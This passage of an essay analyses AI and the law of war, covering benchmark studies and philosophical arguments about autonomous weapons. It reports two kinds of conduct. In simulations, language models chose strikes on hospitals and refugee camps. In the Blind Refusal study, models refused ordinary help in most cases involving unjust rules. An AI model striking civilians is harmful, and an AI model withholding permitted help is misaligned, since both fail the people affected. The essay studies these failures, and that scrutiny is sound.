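All of these requests were openly illegal. A commander's staff are more likely to ask for the quickest way to stop rockets coming from a market, which does not openly ask for anything illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a paper on how AI systems in general could follow the law, calls the refusals encouraging but fragile, because nothing guarantees that models will keep refusing over a long exchange or when they act with more autonomy.

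### Ninety simulated conflicts

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), models chose their own targets. In each simulation, six copies of one model each ran a different unnamed country during an air war. On each of 14 turns, every copy wrote out its reasoning and chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five of the strikes were on military targets such as an airbase, and five were on "dual-use" targets such as a bridge or a power station. The other five were on a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a civilian hospital and a residential city.

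Drinkall tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in 30 simulations each, split equally among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Two of the study's four measures count the civilian and dual-use strikes in each simulation. The other two are the average estimated death toll of a model's civilian and dual-use strikes, and the estimated toll of the deadliest such strike in each simulation. Drinkall estimated the toll for each kind of target by averaging three past attacks, which gave 5 deaths for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital.

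| Measure | Gemini-2.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 16.7% | About a third | 66.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 14.77 | 16.83 | 17.43 |
| Average toll per strike, turns 1–4 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| Average toll per strike, turns 10–14 | 23.3 | 22.0 | 37.4 |

LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than either of the other models to choose at least one civilian target, and it had a higher peak toll than GPT-4o. The models did not differ significantly in how often they chose dual-use targets. As Drinkall explains, the law has no category of dual-use objects. A railway station is a military objective if it meets the treaty's conditions at the time, and a civilian object otherwise. The study therefore counts dual-use strikes as choices that would need careful checking,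 and only civilian strikes as breaches of distinction.

The civilian strikes came in clusters. GPT-4o averaged 1.5 per simulation, and if these had been scattered at random, about 78 per cent of simulations would have had at least one. Only about a third did, with an average of four or five each. Gemini-2.5's simulations follow the same pattern, with 27 civilian strikes in five of them. A country may have been retaliating for an earlier strike, or a model that had chosen one civilian target may have become more likely to choose another. The totals are consistent with both explanations, and either would worry an army that planned to let a model run for days.

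The region also had some effect on a model's choices when the crisis was otherwise the same. Gemini-2.5 chose dual-use targets 1.82 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. A governor would treat the two regions alike unless someone had written a rule about them.

These figures do not predict what the models would do in a real headquarters. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and real planners don't usually include a refugee camp among the possible targets. The models were commercial versions with no military training. The study also didn't compare them with people, so we don't know how often officers would have chosen to strike the hospital in the same game.

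### Why a model can refuse the request and choose the target

GPT-4o refused all but 4 of the 322 open requests in one test, yet it chose civilian targets in about a third of its simulations in the other. Part of the difference is due to the number of choices in each simulation. Six countries choosing three actions on each of 14 turns make up to 252 choices, so 1.5 civilian strikes are about 0.6 per cent of that total. The two rates also measure different things, since nobody in the simulation requested a strike on a camp and the model had plenty of other actions to choose from. But a fault this rare is easy to miss in a test of single questions and is likely to matter over a campaign.

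The form of the task probably matters as well, because a tendency to refuse harmful requests does not necessarily carry over to a model's own choice of actions. Refusal training teaches a model how to respond when a person asks for something harmful, but no one makes a harmful request in the simulation. The model receives a description of the crisis and has to return a short list of actions, one of which is a strike on a hospital.

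Earlier turns also affect later ones, because each new prompt summarizes what the countries have already done. By the tenth turn, the model is continuing a story full of air strikes. Drinkall cites research showing that models which do well on single questions often become inconsistent in longer exchanges, and that small early errors can grow. This would fit the rising death tolls, but the study did not examine the models' written reasoning to find out why they made these choices.

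The civilian strikes would not have been hard to stop. The list labelled the targets, so a governor with a single rule against those five actions would have blocked every civilian strike in all 90 simulations. Explicit checks work very well when somebody has already identified a target as, for example, a hospital. They would have helped much less with the 15 or so dual-use strikes per simulation, because a label can't show whether troops are using a railway station that day.

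### 136 anonymous battles

A harder test, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), requires the model to identify the legal problem itself. Its 136 scenarios are based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. They include human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. In one, based on the 2008 battle for Chad's capital, the model commands government forces defending a city and must draft a plan.

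Li and colleagues scored how often each model's plan respected the legal constraints in a scenario and how often the model mentioned them. They recorded refusals separately.

| Model | Refused scenario | Identified constraints | Complied with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
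| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 70.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 30.2% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 28.7% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 25.4% | 31.0% |

(Li and colleagues date the tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro only in March. Unless they had early access, either the dates or the model's name must be wrong.)

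Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations. Attacks on protected sites accounted for 27 per cent, indiscriminate attacks on civilians for 19 per cent and restricted weapons for 11 per cent. The leading commercial models mostly made subtle errors, such as misjudging proportionality when a plan had several aims. The three smallest models often approved direct strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

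The models that identified more constraints also complied with more of them. Li and colleagues conclude that models violate legal rules mainly because they fail to recognise that the rules apply. Asking the models to look for the rules helps a little, as this explanation would predict. Five of the models have a mode in which they reason at length before answering, which raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points and brought Claude Opus 4.6 to 94.5 per cent.

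Li and colleagues also claim that refusing military questions is "completely decoupled" from obeying the law. This is true of the three leading models, since GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and still complied with the law less. But across all nine models, the three that refused most also complied most, and the three that refused least complied least. Refusals may partly reflect how much safety training a model has had, though they are a poor guide to how well it knows the law.

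The pattern of refusals suggests that some scenarios still contained identifying details. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet states, although the violence was comparable. The models may have recognised the war, in which case their answers may also reflect memorised accounts of what commanders did in it and what lawyers said afterwards. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorised, but they could run their more rigorous check only on the open models.

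The small models matter because they can run on modest hardware inside or near a weapon, without a radio link that the enemy could jam. To save memory and time, engineers often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely. Li and colleagues ran the small models on a gaming laptop and compressed the weights from 16 bits to 4. Compliance by Llama-3.2-3B fell from 31 per cent to 7.5 per cent. Its tactical score, already very low, fell much less steeply. The compressed model still took about 17 seconds on average to reach a decision, well over the researchers' 5-second limit for tactical decisions.

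A governor's explicit rule on hospitals takes up only a few lines, so engineers can put it on a cheap chip without weakening it. But a learned tendency is spread across a model's weights, and rounding those weights to compress the model can unintentionally weaken the tendency. An army would therefore have to test the exact version it installs, because the full model's score may be a poor guide to how the compressed one behaves.

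Large models also did worse when information was removed. When Li and colleagues deleted 60 per cent of the sentences in a scenario, Claude Opus 4.6's tactical score fell from 0.84 to 0.52. If facts about terrain and civilians were missing but troop numbers remained, models often based the plan on the troop numbers. They did not generally become cautious or request more information. Arkin's governor has a similar weakness when a clinic is missing from its map. A language model could at least flag that the building's contents are unknown, but the models in this test often failed to.

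### Keeping rules that deserve to be broken

These tests all count departures from the law as failures. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studied the opposite failure, in which a model upholds a rule that nobody should uphold. It used 1,290 invented cases in which a user asks for help getting round a rule. Some were control cases in which the rule was just. In the others, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, officials were applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. In one case, a journalist wanted to evade an authoritarian government's censorship.

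Pattison and colleagues tested 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. The models failed to help in 75.4 per cent of the cases where the rule did not deserve obedience. This figure includes replies that offered sympathy or suggested a lawyer but did not give the requested help. Some caution is reasonable, because a model cannot check whether a stranger's story is true and the requested information may be dangerous. But they still failed to help in 59.6 per cent of the cases that required no dangerous knowledge.

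Many of the models could identify what was wrong with the rule. In more than half of the replies that withheld help, the model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience. The true share may be lower, because the language model that marked the replies credited them with this more readily than human reviewers did. A model can therefore produce a sensible argument against a rule and still enforce it. Grok-4 helped far more often, in 58 per cent of the cases with defective rules, but it also helped users evade the just rules in a third of the control cases, so it was not much better at telling good rules from bad ones.

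Only 47 of the cases concern military command, and the study does not test the law of war. An army might welcome the result, since it may not want software that helps soldiers get round orders they dislike, but an order can be unlawful. If a conscript asks how to avoid taking part in the unlawful shelling of a village, a model that treats his commander's order as the rule may refuse to help him, while a model that gives priority to the law should help. Refusing to help break rules is useful only if the model can work out which rule has authority, and the study gives reason to doubt that refusals depend on which rule does.

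### Who supplies the right answers?

A compliance score depends on someone's view of what the law requires. Mavi and colleagues had the easiest task, because the Red Cross had already listed the rules and almost any lawyer would condemn the requests in their test. Drinkall decided in advance which targets counted as civilian. That label is uncontroversial for a refugee camp, but a commercial airport can become a military objective if an air force starts using it.

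Scoring WARBENCH required much more judgement. Three experts in military law turned broad principles into checklists, which GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 used to mark the plans by majority vote. The checklist for proportionality compares the expected military advantage with the expected civilian harm, using past cases as a guide. But experts disagree widely about how many civilian deaths a given advantage can justify, so the count for disproportionate force, the largest category of violations, might have been different if three other experts had written the checklist.

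The marking adds further uncertainty. Li and colleagues compared the AI judges with human experts on 27 scenarios. Using the checklists, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each agreed with the experts on 25, and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed on 23. Without checklists, the five models compared agreed with the experts only 71 per cent of the time on average, so the experts' checklists clearly helped. But even with them, the judges disagreed with the experts often enough to make the 3.5-point gap between the top two models hard to interpret.

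The models used as judges also marked their own work, and they finished first, second and fourth of the nine models. Strong models may simply be good at both planning and marking, but language models can favour their own writing. Pattison and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, in which Gemini 3 Pro wrote the cases and GPT-5.4 marked the replies, though people checked samples of both. They also kept only cases in which a reasonable person would see the injustice at once, which makes the correct answers more certain but leaves out the disputes that most need judgement.

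In 2024, the American military's research agency, DARPA, began a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) to develop tests for autonomous systems, not to build the systems themselves. Its teams are meant to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a system is to act in it. They plan to generate many variations of a scenario at increasing levels of difficulty, guided by the Defense Department's principles for responsible AI. The announced plans describe a method but include no scores to compare with those of the language models.

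GPT-4o scored 98.8 per cent on open requests for war crimes and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92 per cent on real battles, but the second test is much harder, so comparing the scores reveals little about which model is more lawful. A scale of difficulty would make such results easier to compare, but DARPA's teams would need someone to decide what makes one case harder than another. One starting point would be how much qualified lawyers disagree. If nine out of ten would forbid a strike, a system should lose marks for recommending it. If the lawyers split evenly over the launcher in the market, the test could instead reward a system for flagging the case as disputed and referring it to the officer.

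## Does a machine that follows every rule exercise moral judgement?

Future software might pass every test of this kind, choosing as the best military lawyers do and referring a case to an officer whenever those lawyers would disagree. Many critics would still object to arming it. Some expect it to do wrong where the law gives poor guidance, as in the case of the rocket crew eating supper an hour before a ceasefire. Others would object even if it never did wrong, because it would kill people without having a moral reason to. Some critics also worry about the officers who come to depend on it.

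The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make both objections to the machine itself in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They wanted objections that better engineering could never remove and that would not count equally against driverless cars.

### Can a list of principles capture moral judgement?

Their codifiability argument has four steps:

1. A machine can act only on principles that its programmers have spelled out.
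2. No list of principles, however long, captures moral judgement.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.
4. So a machine will make moral mistakes in war, however good its sensors and its aim.

The legal scholar John Danaher sets out the first three steps in much this form on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. The last step relies on distinguishing three kinds of mistake. A weapon makes an empirical mistake if it takes a mop for a rifle, and a practical one if it fires too late. Purves and colleagues accept that machines may make fewer of both than soldiers do. A weapon makes a moral mistake when it has the facts right and hits what it aims at, but should not have fired.

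The claim that no list of rules is enough for moral judgement goes back to Aristotle, and its best-known modern defender is John McDowell. He argued in 1979 that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part, and that however subtle the code, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". An army medic's rule might be to treat the most badly wounded first. This rule fails when the worst casualty is certain to die and the same time would save three others, so someone adds an exception. The exception fails if the dying man is the only one who knows where the mines are. Each correction is easy once somebody has seen the case, but on McDowell's view the corrections never end, and a good medic copes without having learned them in advance.

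Following the medic's rule would be wrong even though the rule is clear, so this problem differs from Hart's open texture, which concerns whether a word fits a case.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement rests on general principles at all, because a fact that is a reason for one act may be a reason against another. The speed of an attack usually counts in its favour, but counts against it if the enemy is about to surrender. Most moral philosophers are less radical, but Purves and colleagues' argument does not depend on Dancy being right. They point out that even defenders of principles leave room for judgement. John Stuart Mill thought that no rule of conduct could be free of exceptions. W. D. Ross held that when duties conflict, a person can only study the situation and form a considered opinion. If people need judgement to apply a list of principles,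 giving a machine the list will not give it that judgement.

### Machines without a list

The first step is the weak one. Danaher points out that engineers can also have a machine infer principles from a large set of examples, or might one day copy the workings of a brain, and neither method requires anyone to write the principles down. He made this objection when machine learning was much less capable, and it is far stronger now that most advanced systems are trained.

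McDowell claims that no list of general principles, mechanically applied, gives the right moral verdict in every situation. The argument seems to confuse this with the claim that no other procedure can come close, which does not follow. A neural network computes its verdicts without any such list. Testing is needed to find out how often those verdicts are right, although people who disagree about the right verdict will also disagree about the results.

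Some evidence already suggests that a machine can do more than consult a list. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the best language model identified about nine in ten of the legal constraints without anyone pointing them out or writing a rule for each scenario. However, recognising legal issues in a written scenario is much easier than judging well in a real battle.

Purves and colleagues also defend their argument by citing the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that human skill depends on tacit knowledge that no set of explicit instructions could reproduce. They also mention the view that moral judgement requires consciousness, which they doubt a computer will ever have. They say that these claims, if true, hold for every future machine. Danaher replies that the nature of moral judgement and the limits of machines are both too uncertain to support such a confident conclusion, and that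 claims about what AI can never do tend to be disproved. The appeal to consciousness also changes the argument, because the fourth step is about a machine's verdicts. Even if a machine would need consciousness to judge as we do, it might reach the same verdicts without it.

Assuming perfect legal compliance also weakens the codifiability argument, because a machine that always applied legal words such as "excessive" correctly would already match good human judgement on some of the hardest moral questions in war. So either the argument rules out perfect compliance, or it applies only to choices the law leaves open.

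### Howard's virtuous machines

The philosopher Don Howard agrees that nobody can write a rule for every contingency, but draws the opposite conclusion. In Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, he proposes adding a second layer to Arkin's design. Arkin programs in the law and the rules of engagement from the top down. Howard would also work from the bottom up, using neural networks to train machines as "moral learners" that acquire habits of good response, much as children do. The idea comes from virtue ethics, which starts from good character instead of rules or consequences, and Howard credits Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen with an earlier version.

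Arkin objects that a trained network is a black box that cannot justify its choices, and that its operator cannot reliably predict them. Howard answers that people are unpredictable too, and that they mostly invent their reasons afterwards when pressed for them, so we shouldn't demand more of robots. This reply is fair on justification but weaker on prediction, because a new recruit resembles millions of people whose conduct in war we know something about. A newly trained network may match those people on every test and still differ in ways nobody has thought to look for.

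Children also learn from how others react to them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that since military robots will sometimes make mistakes, engineers should want them to interpret and respond to human blame. This would be useful for training, but an engineer can make a robot change its behaviour after criticism without making it care that it hurt someone.

Other critics ask whose morality the machine should learn. Howard would welcome some variety, and suggests that health-care robots in Saudi Arabia might rightly have different habits about touching patients from those in Europe. For weapons, he thinks states already agree on international law and the just war theory behind it. This answer is in tension with his own proposal. He turned to virtue because written rules don't cover every case, but states agree mainly on the written rules. In the other cases, the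 machine's teachers would have to rely on their own moral views.

Howard may still be right that a trained machine could behave better than one with only a list of rules. But Aristotle thought that a virtuous person also chooses good acts for their own sake, and a machine with excellent habits might not choose anything for its own sake.

### Acting for the right reasons

The right-reasons argument allows the machine to make no mistakes at all:

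1. Anyone or anything that decides to kill in war ought to act for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must have attitudes such as beliefs and desires, or must take some fact to count in favour of the act.
3. A machine has no such attitudes.
4. So a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even when it does exactly what a good soldier would do.
5. So there is always a moral reason against letting a machine decide to kill.

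Purves and colleagues support the first step with examples. In one, a sociopath joins the army of a state fighting a just war. He takes no pleasure in harming people, but the harm means nothing to him. He follows orders, kills only lawful targets and obeys the rule of proportionality. In another, a racist joins up because the invaders belong to an ethnic group he hates. He also follows every rule, but he kills scores of enemy soldiers out of hatred. If we are uneasy about sending either man to fight, we seem to care about more than whether soldiers obey the law. They argue that machines would be like the sociopath.

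The racist is a poor model for a machine, because he acts for a terrible reason and a machine acts for no reason. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses this difference against the argument. It holds that sending weapons that cannot act for wrong reasons is morally better than sending troops who might. Real soldiers probably act for the right reasons most of the time, but some will act out of hatred or revenge. If we judged by reasons alone, human troops would be preferable only if they always acted for the right ones.

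The sociopath is closer to a machine, but our unease about him may have other sources. He keeps every rule in the example, yet it is hard not to wonder what he would do if his orders changed or nobody was watching. We also expect human beings to care about one another, so his indifference is a defect in him, whereas nobody thinks a torpedo is callous. Purves and colleagues address the related point that armies already contain some sociopaths. They reply that failing to screen out a few is very different from a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight. That is true, but a government that adopted such a policy would be showing contempt for the enemy, whereas a government might choose machines because it wants fewer civilians to die.

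Even if a person's reasons matter morally, they may not determine whether an act is right. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper gives customers the correct change only because honesty is good for business. He deserves no praise, but he hasn't cheated anyone. Similarly, a soldier who spares a prisoner in the hope of a medal has done what he should. Purves and colleagues take the more demanding view that acting rightly requires the right intention. They draw on Augustine and the just war tradition, and compare soldiers with police officers, whose motives we judge even when they are on duty. Other philosophers would say that a bad motive makes the officer worse without making a lawful arrest wrong. The law of war mostly fits this second view, because a soldier who follows the rules on attack for a bad reason has still followed them.

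The claim that machines have no beliefs or desires is also harder to defend than it was in 2015. A language model can write that civilians are present and then recommend holding fire. Its words look like a reason, but they may not describe what produced the recommendation, and philosophers disagree about whether the model believes anything. Purves and colleagues were already departing from an earlier article by Robert Sparrow, which assumed that intelligent machines would have beliefs and desires, at least in a loose sense.

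### Heller: the weapon does not decide

Heller would reject the right-reasons argument at the start, because he thinks it mistakes a tool for a person. In his view, the weapon only carries out people's rules, so whenever it kills, a person has decided to kill. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) similarly argues that these machines get their goals from us, and that they can malfunction but cannot commit war crimes. If so, we should ask about the commander's reasons, and an officer who launches a drone to stop rockets hitting her brigade may have good ones.

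The International Committee of the Red Cross has questioned this view because the person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, and so may not be applying her intention to each attack. Heller replies that militaries have long used weapons in this way. When a helicopter crew fires a Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, it seeks out any submarine within range. Gunners laying down barrage fire aim to fill an area rather than choose individual targets within it.

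Purves and colleagues argue that an autonomous weapon, unlike ordinary weapons, is not inert, since its purpose is to decide "who should live or die". Which side is right seems to depend on how much the commander leaves the weapon to decide. If only enemy submarines are within range, the torpedo has no morally important decision left to make. But if a drone must work out whether the expected deaths would be excessive, it will decide a question that its commander has not considered.

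Heller's reply is therefore most convincing for simple weapons. It is less convincing for the trained systems that are the best answer to the codifiability argument, because nobody wrote the rules they follow. A defender of autonomous weapons who says that the machine has learned something like judgement can't easily also claim that it only carries out its programmers' decisions.

However, the idea that the weapon decides has an odd result of its own, which Purves and colleagues acknowledge. An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it, while one with good sensors and software might spare a farmer and kill only soldiers. On their account, the better mine is open to a serious moral objection that the ordinary one is not, because only the better mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They avoid recommending the ordinary mine by saying that this objection must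 be weighed against other considerations, including farmers' lives.

Heller also answers three objections about the person who kills or dies. One is that a killer should have to bear the psychological burden of killing. Heller replies that soldiers in a firefight mostly think about surviving, and cites a drone pilot who compared killing people to squashing an ant. He also cites studies that found much less post-traumatic stress among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat. Howard, however, reports very high rates of stress among drone operators, and suggests that this is partly because they may watch a target and his family for hours. Even if Howard is right, it would be strange to make suffering a condition of killing lawfully, since the soldiers least troubled by killing may follow the rules perfectly well.

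Other critics say a killer should risk his own life. Heller answers that snipers and bomber crews often face little risk from the people they kill, and that exposing soldiers to needless danger only adds to the deaths. The last objection is that a machine violates the dignity of its victims by treating them as data. Heller replies that a bomber crew at 25,000 feet sees no more of the people below than a machine does, and that a victim usually cannot tell whether a person or a machine fired the missile.

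These comparisons show that the objections apply to more than autonomous weapons, but not that the objections are mistaken. Someone who believes that killing people as data points is wrong could conclude that much modern bombing is wrong too. Heller acknowledges that the strictest versions cannot be rebutted, because a reader either accepts their premises or does not. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, who are themselves critics, admit in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that opponents have struggled to explain why it should matter so much whether a combatant is killed by a machine or a person.

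### Kalpouzos: law that no algorithm can hold

In *Double Elevation*, Kalpouzos (2020) makes a related objection about law itself. He thinks his fellow lawyers spend too much time asking whether new weapons are compatible with the law of war, because the question treats law as a set of finished rules that a good enough machine could apply. He argues that the value of law lies in what computation cannot capture. MacIntosh holds almost the opposite view, that law should be automated as far as possible because it already resembles a machine.

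The "double elevation" in Kalpouzos's title refers to two hopes that people have long placed in military technology. One is to rise above the enemy, physically and morally, by striking from a safe distance. The other is to rise above oneself by replacing weak human judgement with something more reliable. Kalpouzos gives the example of Operation Igloo White, in which American forces hid sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos to detect body heat, engine noise and even the smell of urine. The signals appeared on screens in Thailand and guided air strikes. In 1969 General William Westmoreland predicted an automated battlefield within ten years, but the operation was a complete failure. That is a good reason to be wary of generals' predictions, but the failure of sensors fifty years ago is weak evidence about what software can do now.

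Kalpouzos mainly argues that "a perfect code is impossible". Experts may be unable to agree on the rules to put into it. Even if they agreed, he thinks the rules would become counterfeit once engineers separated them from the people who live by them. He borrows this idea from critics of AI, including Dreyfus, who held that things matter to us because of our bodies, needs, pains and culture. A machine would need a model of all this for the same things to matter to it in the same way. Kalpouzos says machine learning has the same problem, because a trained network imitates the results of human thought without thinking.

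His forecasts have proved poor. In 2020 he wrote that AI had so far failed at anything beyond mechanical tasks and could never succeed, but language models have since done much that few people would call mechanical. The survey of experts on proportionality showed a more lasting problem, which is the lack of agreed rules. This also affects trained systems, because someone has to choose the examples they learn from.

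The charge that machines counterfeit moral judgement does not depend on how well they perform. Kalpouzos says that when critics describe what computers can't do, they include what computers shouldn't try to do. He recalls an exchange in which the AI pioneer John McCarthy asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called the question "a monstrous obscenity". But when software stops an attack on a hospital, the protection its patients receive is real, and much of the law's value to them lies in not being bombed.

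Kalpouzos makes a stronger argument about the people who maintain the law. He wants soldiers and lawyers to act as its custodians, interpreting its rules and taking responsibility for them as well as applying them. People work out what "excessive" means partly by deciding cases and having others challenge their decisions. If software decided most cases using an interpretation that engineers had fixed in advance, fewer people would have to think about whether that interpretation was right. A government could reduce this loss by having lawyers regularly argue over a sample of the machine's decisions, though no person would have made the judgements they were reviewing.

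### Noll: can law address a machine at all?

Gregor Noll, another legal scholar, argues that states cannot subject algorithmic warfare to law. Kendall (2019) explains his reasoning in *Law's Ends*. A written law is at first only a text outside the people it governs, which Noll calls "excarnate". It becomes "incarnate" when people study it and make it part of how they act, which requires human consciousness. Noll describes the law of war as a kind of call to use weapons responsibly, addressed to someone who can answer. Code is a command that simply acts on the world, so it is not addressed to anyone in this way.

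Noll also relies on an old puzzle about rules. An officer might look for a further rule to tell her when harm is "excessive". But that rule would contain words such as "serious" or "important", and she would need another rule to apply those. Since this cannot go on for ever, she has to use judgement at some point. Noll concludes that law cannot reach beyond the minds capable of it.

The puzzle is real, but a machine does not go on for ever either, because its software compares one number with another and produces an answer. Noll must therefore also claim that only a conscious mind can apply a rule, as opposed to behaving in line with it. Someone could accept this claim and still defend using the machine in war by arguing, as Wood does about distinction, that the law addresses the commander and not the weapon. Like Heller's reply, this argument works only if the commander has herself judged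 what the law requires her to judge.

Kendall quotes Noll's remark that a weapon under the law's authority would no longer be an autonomous weapon. The remark is true if "autonomous" means giving laws to oneself, as the Greek roots suggest. Under the ordinary military definition, a drone that selects its own targets within legal limits is still autonomous.

Kendall doubts that Noll's account covers all law, because it fits a western, monotheistic tradition of written commands and individual conscience better than the legal orders that existed elsewhere before colonial rule. She also asks whose purposes the law of war would serve if machines did obey it. European powers developed much of it while they were dividing up Africa. Between the world wars, she writes, "civilians" mainly meant people caught up in wars between Europeans, not the inhabitants of colonies. An automated bomber that perfectly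 applied the law as those powers understood it could have destroyed a colonial village without detecting any violation. Most pilots of the time did no better, but some people eventually saw that this definition of civilians was wrong, and they could not have learned that by applying it more accurately.

### What happens to the people who rely on the code

The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that treating ethics as a technical problem weakens the moral agency of the people who use the solution. Renic and Schwarz draw on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after the invention of the atomic bomb. Anders feared that people could be used "like screws in a machine" and contribute to actions they would never approve of if they could imagine the results. Renic and Schwarz also cite the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had a similar fear of organisations that use human beings as parts.

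This might happen to the officer watching the market. Her screen shows the smaller missile's ratio of harm to advantage beside the permitted limit, and she only has to check whether one number is lower than the other. She may still think about the people among the stalls on the first day, but after two hundred such decisions she may have stopped asking whether she should kill them, without noticing the change. She would still be making each decision herself, and every answer the software gives may be legally correct.

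Kalpouzos draws a similar conclusion about proposals to keep a human "in the loop". He warns that if the loop becomes more mechanical, people will turn into the "killer robots" that campaigners want to ban. He quotes the sociologist Harry Collins, who is less afraid of brilliant computers than of people surrendering to stupid ones that seem to have solved a problem. The staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence before the attack on Minab seem to have made this kind of error.

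But armies made people act mechanically before they had computers. Kalpouzos notes that Collins himself considers initial military training the best example of an activity that replaces thought with drilled behaviour. Soldiers learn to react before they can reflect, partly because a soldier who stops to reflect may die. So we should compare the officer reading numbers on her screen to a trained officer with a checklist, not to someone with hours to deliberate.

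Software could also prompt people to think. It might have the officer write down her own view of the attack before displaying a ratio, or show her a case in which a similar ratio led to a decision that others later condemned. The discussions of film clips in Iraq seem to have improved soldiers' conduct, so moral attention can improve as well as decline.

Schwarz's claim is partly a prediction, which an army could test by giving half of a group of officers the software for six months while the other half worked without it. Both halves would then judge new cases without the software, including some attacks that were lawful but plainly wrong. If the officers who had used the software approved more of those attacks, that would strongly support Schwarz's claim. If they did as well as the others, the danger would be smaller than she thinks, at least over six months.

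### If machines cause fewer wrongful deaths

Purves and colleagues, quoted by Heller, imagine a war in which autonomous weapons would cut civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000. They say this "might very well override" the fact that the weapons do not act for the right reasons. Sparrow, who thinks that such weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity, concedes that saving noncombatants would create a strong case for using them. The right-reasons objection would still apply in such a war, but the lives saved would outweigh it. Its defenders do not say how many lives that takes, and their argument provides no way to determine whether saving 50 would be enough if saving 9,000 is.

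The codifiability argument does worse, because it relies on the claim that the machine would make moral mistakes. Danaher compares a soldier of sound judgement, who is slow and picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, with a machine that has no moral judgement and picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 attacks, the soldier would choose wrongly 200 times and the machine 50 times. If these figures include moral mistakes, they already account for the critic's objection, and the soldier's better understanding of morality would not help the people wrongly attacked in the 150 additional cases.

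However, the figures might omit some moral mistakes. If investigators count a death as wrongful only when it is unlawful, neither total will include killing the rocket crew at supper. A machine could then have the better record while killing many people whom a decent soldier would have spared. A fair comparison would also have to include lawful killings that were wrong, and investigators would often disagree about which those were.

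Schwarz's objection is the hardest to answer by pointing to a lower death toll, because the harm she describes may come later. An army might save civilians this year by relying on software, and find in ten years that few of its officers are able or willing to question an order that the software accepts. This year's casualty figures would not include that harm. But the harm is uncertain, and a government would need good evidence of it before letting civilians die to prevent it.

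The right-reasons argument concerns decisions to kill, and a device that can only block a soldier's shot never makes one. The soldier supplies the reasons for firing, good or bad, and nobody needs a special motive to be justified in leaving someone alive. An ethical governor fitted to a soldier's own weapon would therefore avoid the objection that Purves and colleagues raise against autonomous weapons. Schwarz's objection would still apply, because a soldier who trusts the governor to catch his mistakes may take less care to avoid them.

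## What is lost when legal permissions become machine instructions?

A governor that can only block shots leaves a soldier free to hold his fire for his own reasons. An autonomous weapon also needs an instruction to attack, and the law of armed conflict doesn't provide one. The law forbids some attacks and permits the rest, but it doesn't generally require an army to attack a lawful target, so programmers must find the instruction elsewhere. The simplest instruction would be to attack every lawful target the weapon identifies, which would turn legal permission into a requirement.

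### Permitted harm and actual harm

In *Programmed to Obey*, the legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may come to follow the law better than soldiers do, but they still object to them. In a shorter version of the argument, they describe the law as a ceiling on the harm that armies may do. Actual harm is usually lower because armies leave many lawful targets alone. They may do so out of compassion, to make reconciliation easier after the war, or for no clear reason. A weapon that attacked every lawful target would raise the harm to that ceiling.

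Suppose an army finds 100 lawful targets in a district, and attacking any one of them would kill one civilian, which would not be excessive. Soldiers attack 60 of the targets. They also make three unlawful attacks that kill five civilians each, so 75 civilians die in all. A machine that makes no unlawful attacks but strikes all 100 targets kills 100 civilians, as well as many more enemy soldiers. If the soldiers had made nine unlawful attacks instead of three, they would have killed 105 civilians, and the machine would have done less harm to civilians. (The figures are invented, and they ignore the possibility that extra attacks would shorten the war.)

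Some of this gap is accidental, because soldiers also miss chances to attack when they are asleep, short of ammunition or looking the other way. A tireless machine would remove some of that accidental restraint, even if nobody on its side had ever chosen to spare an enemy.

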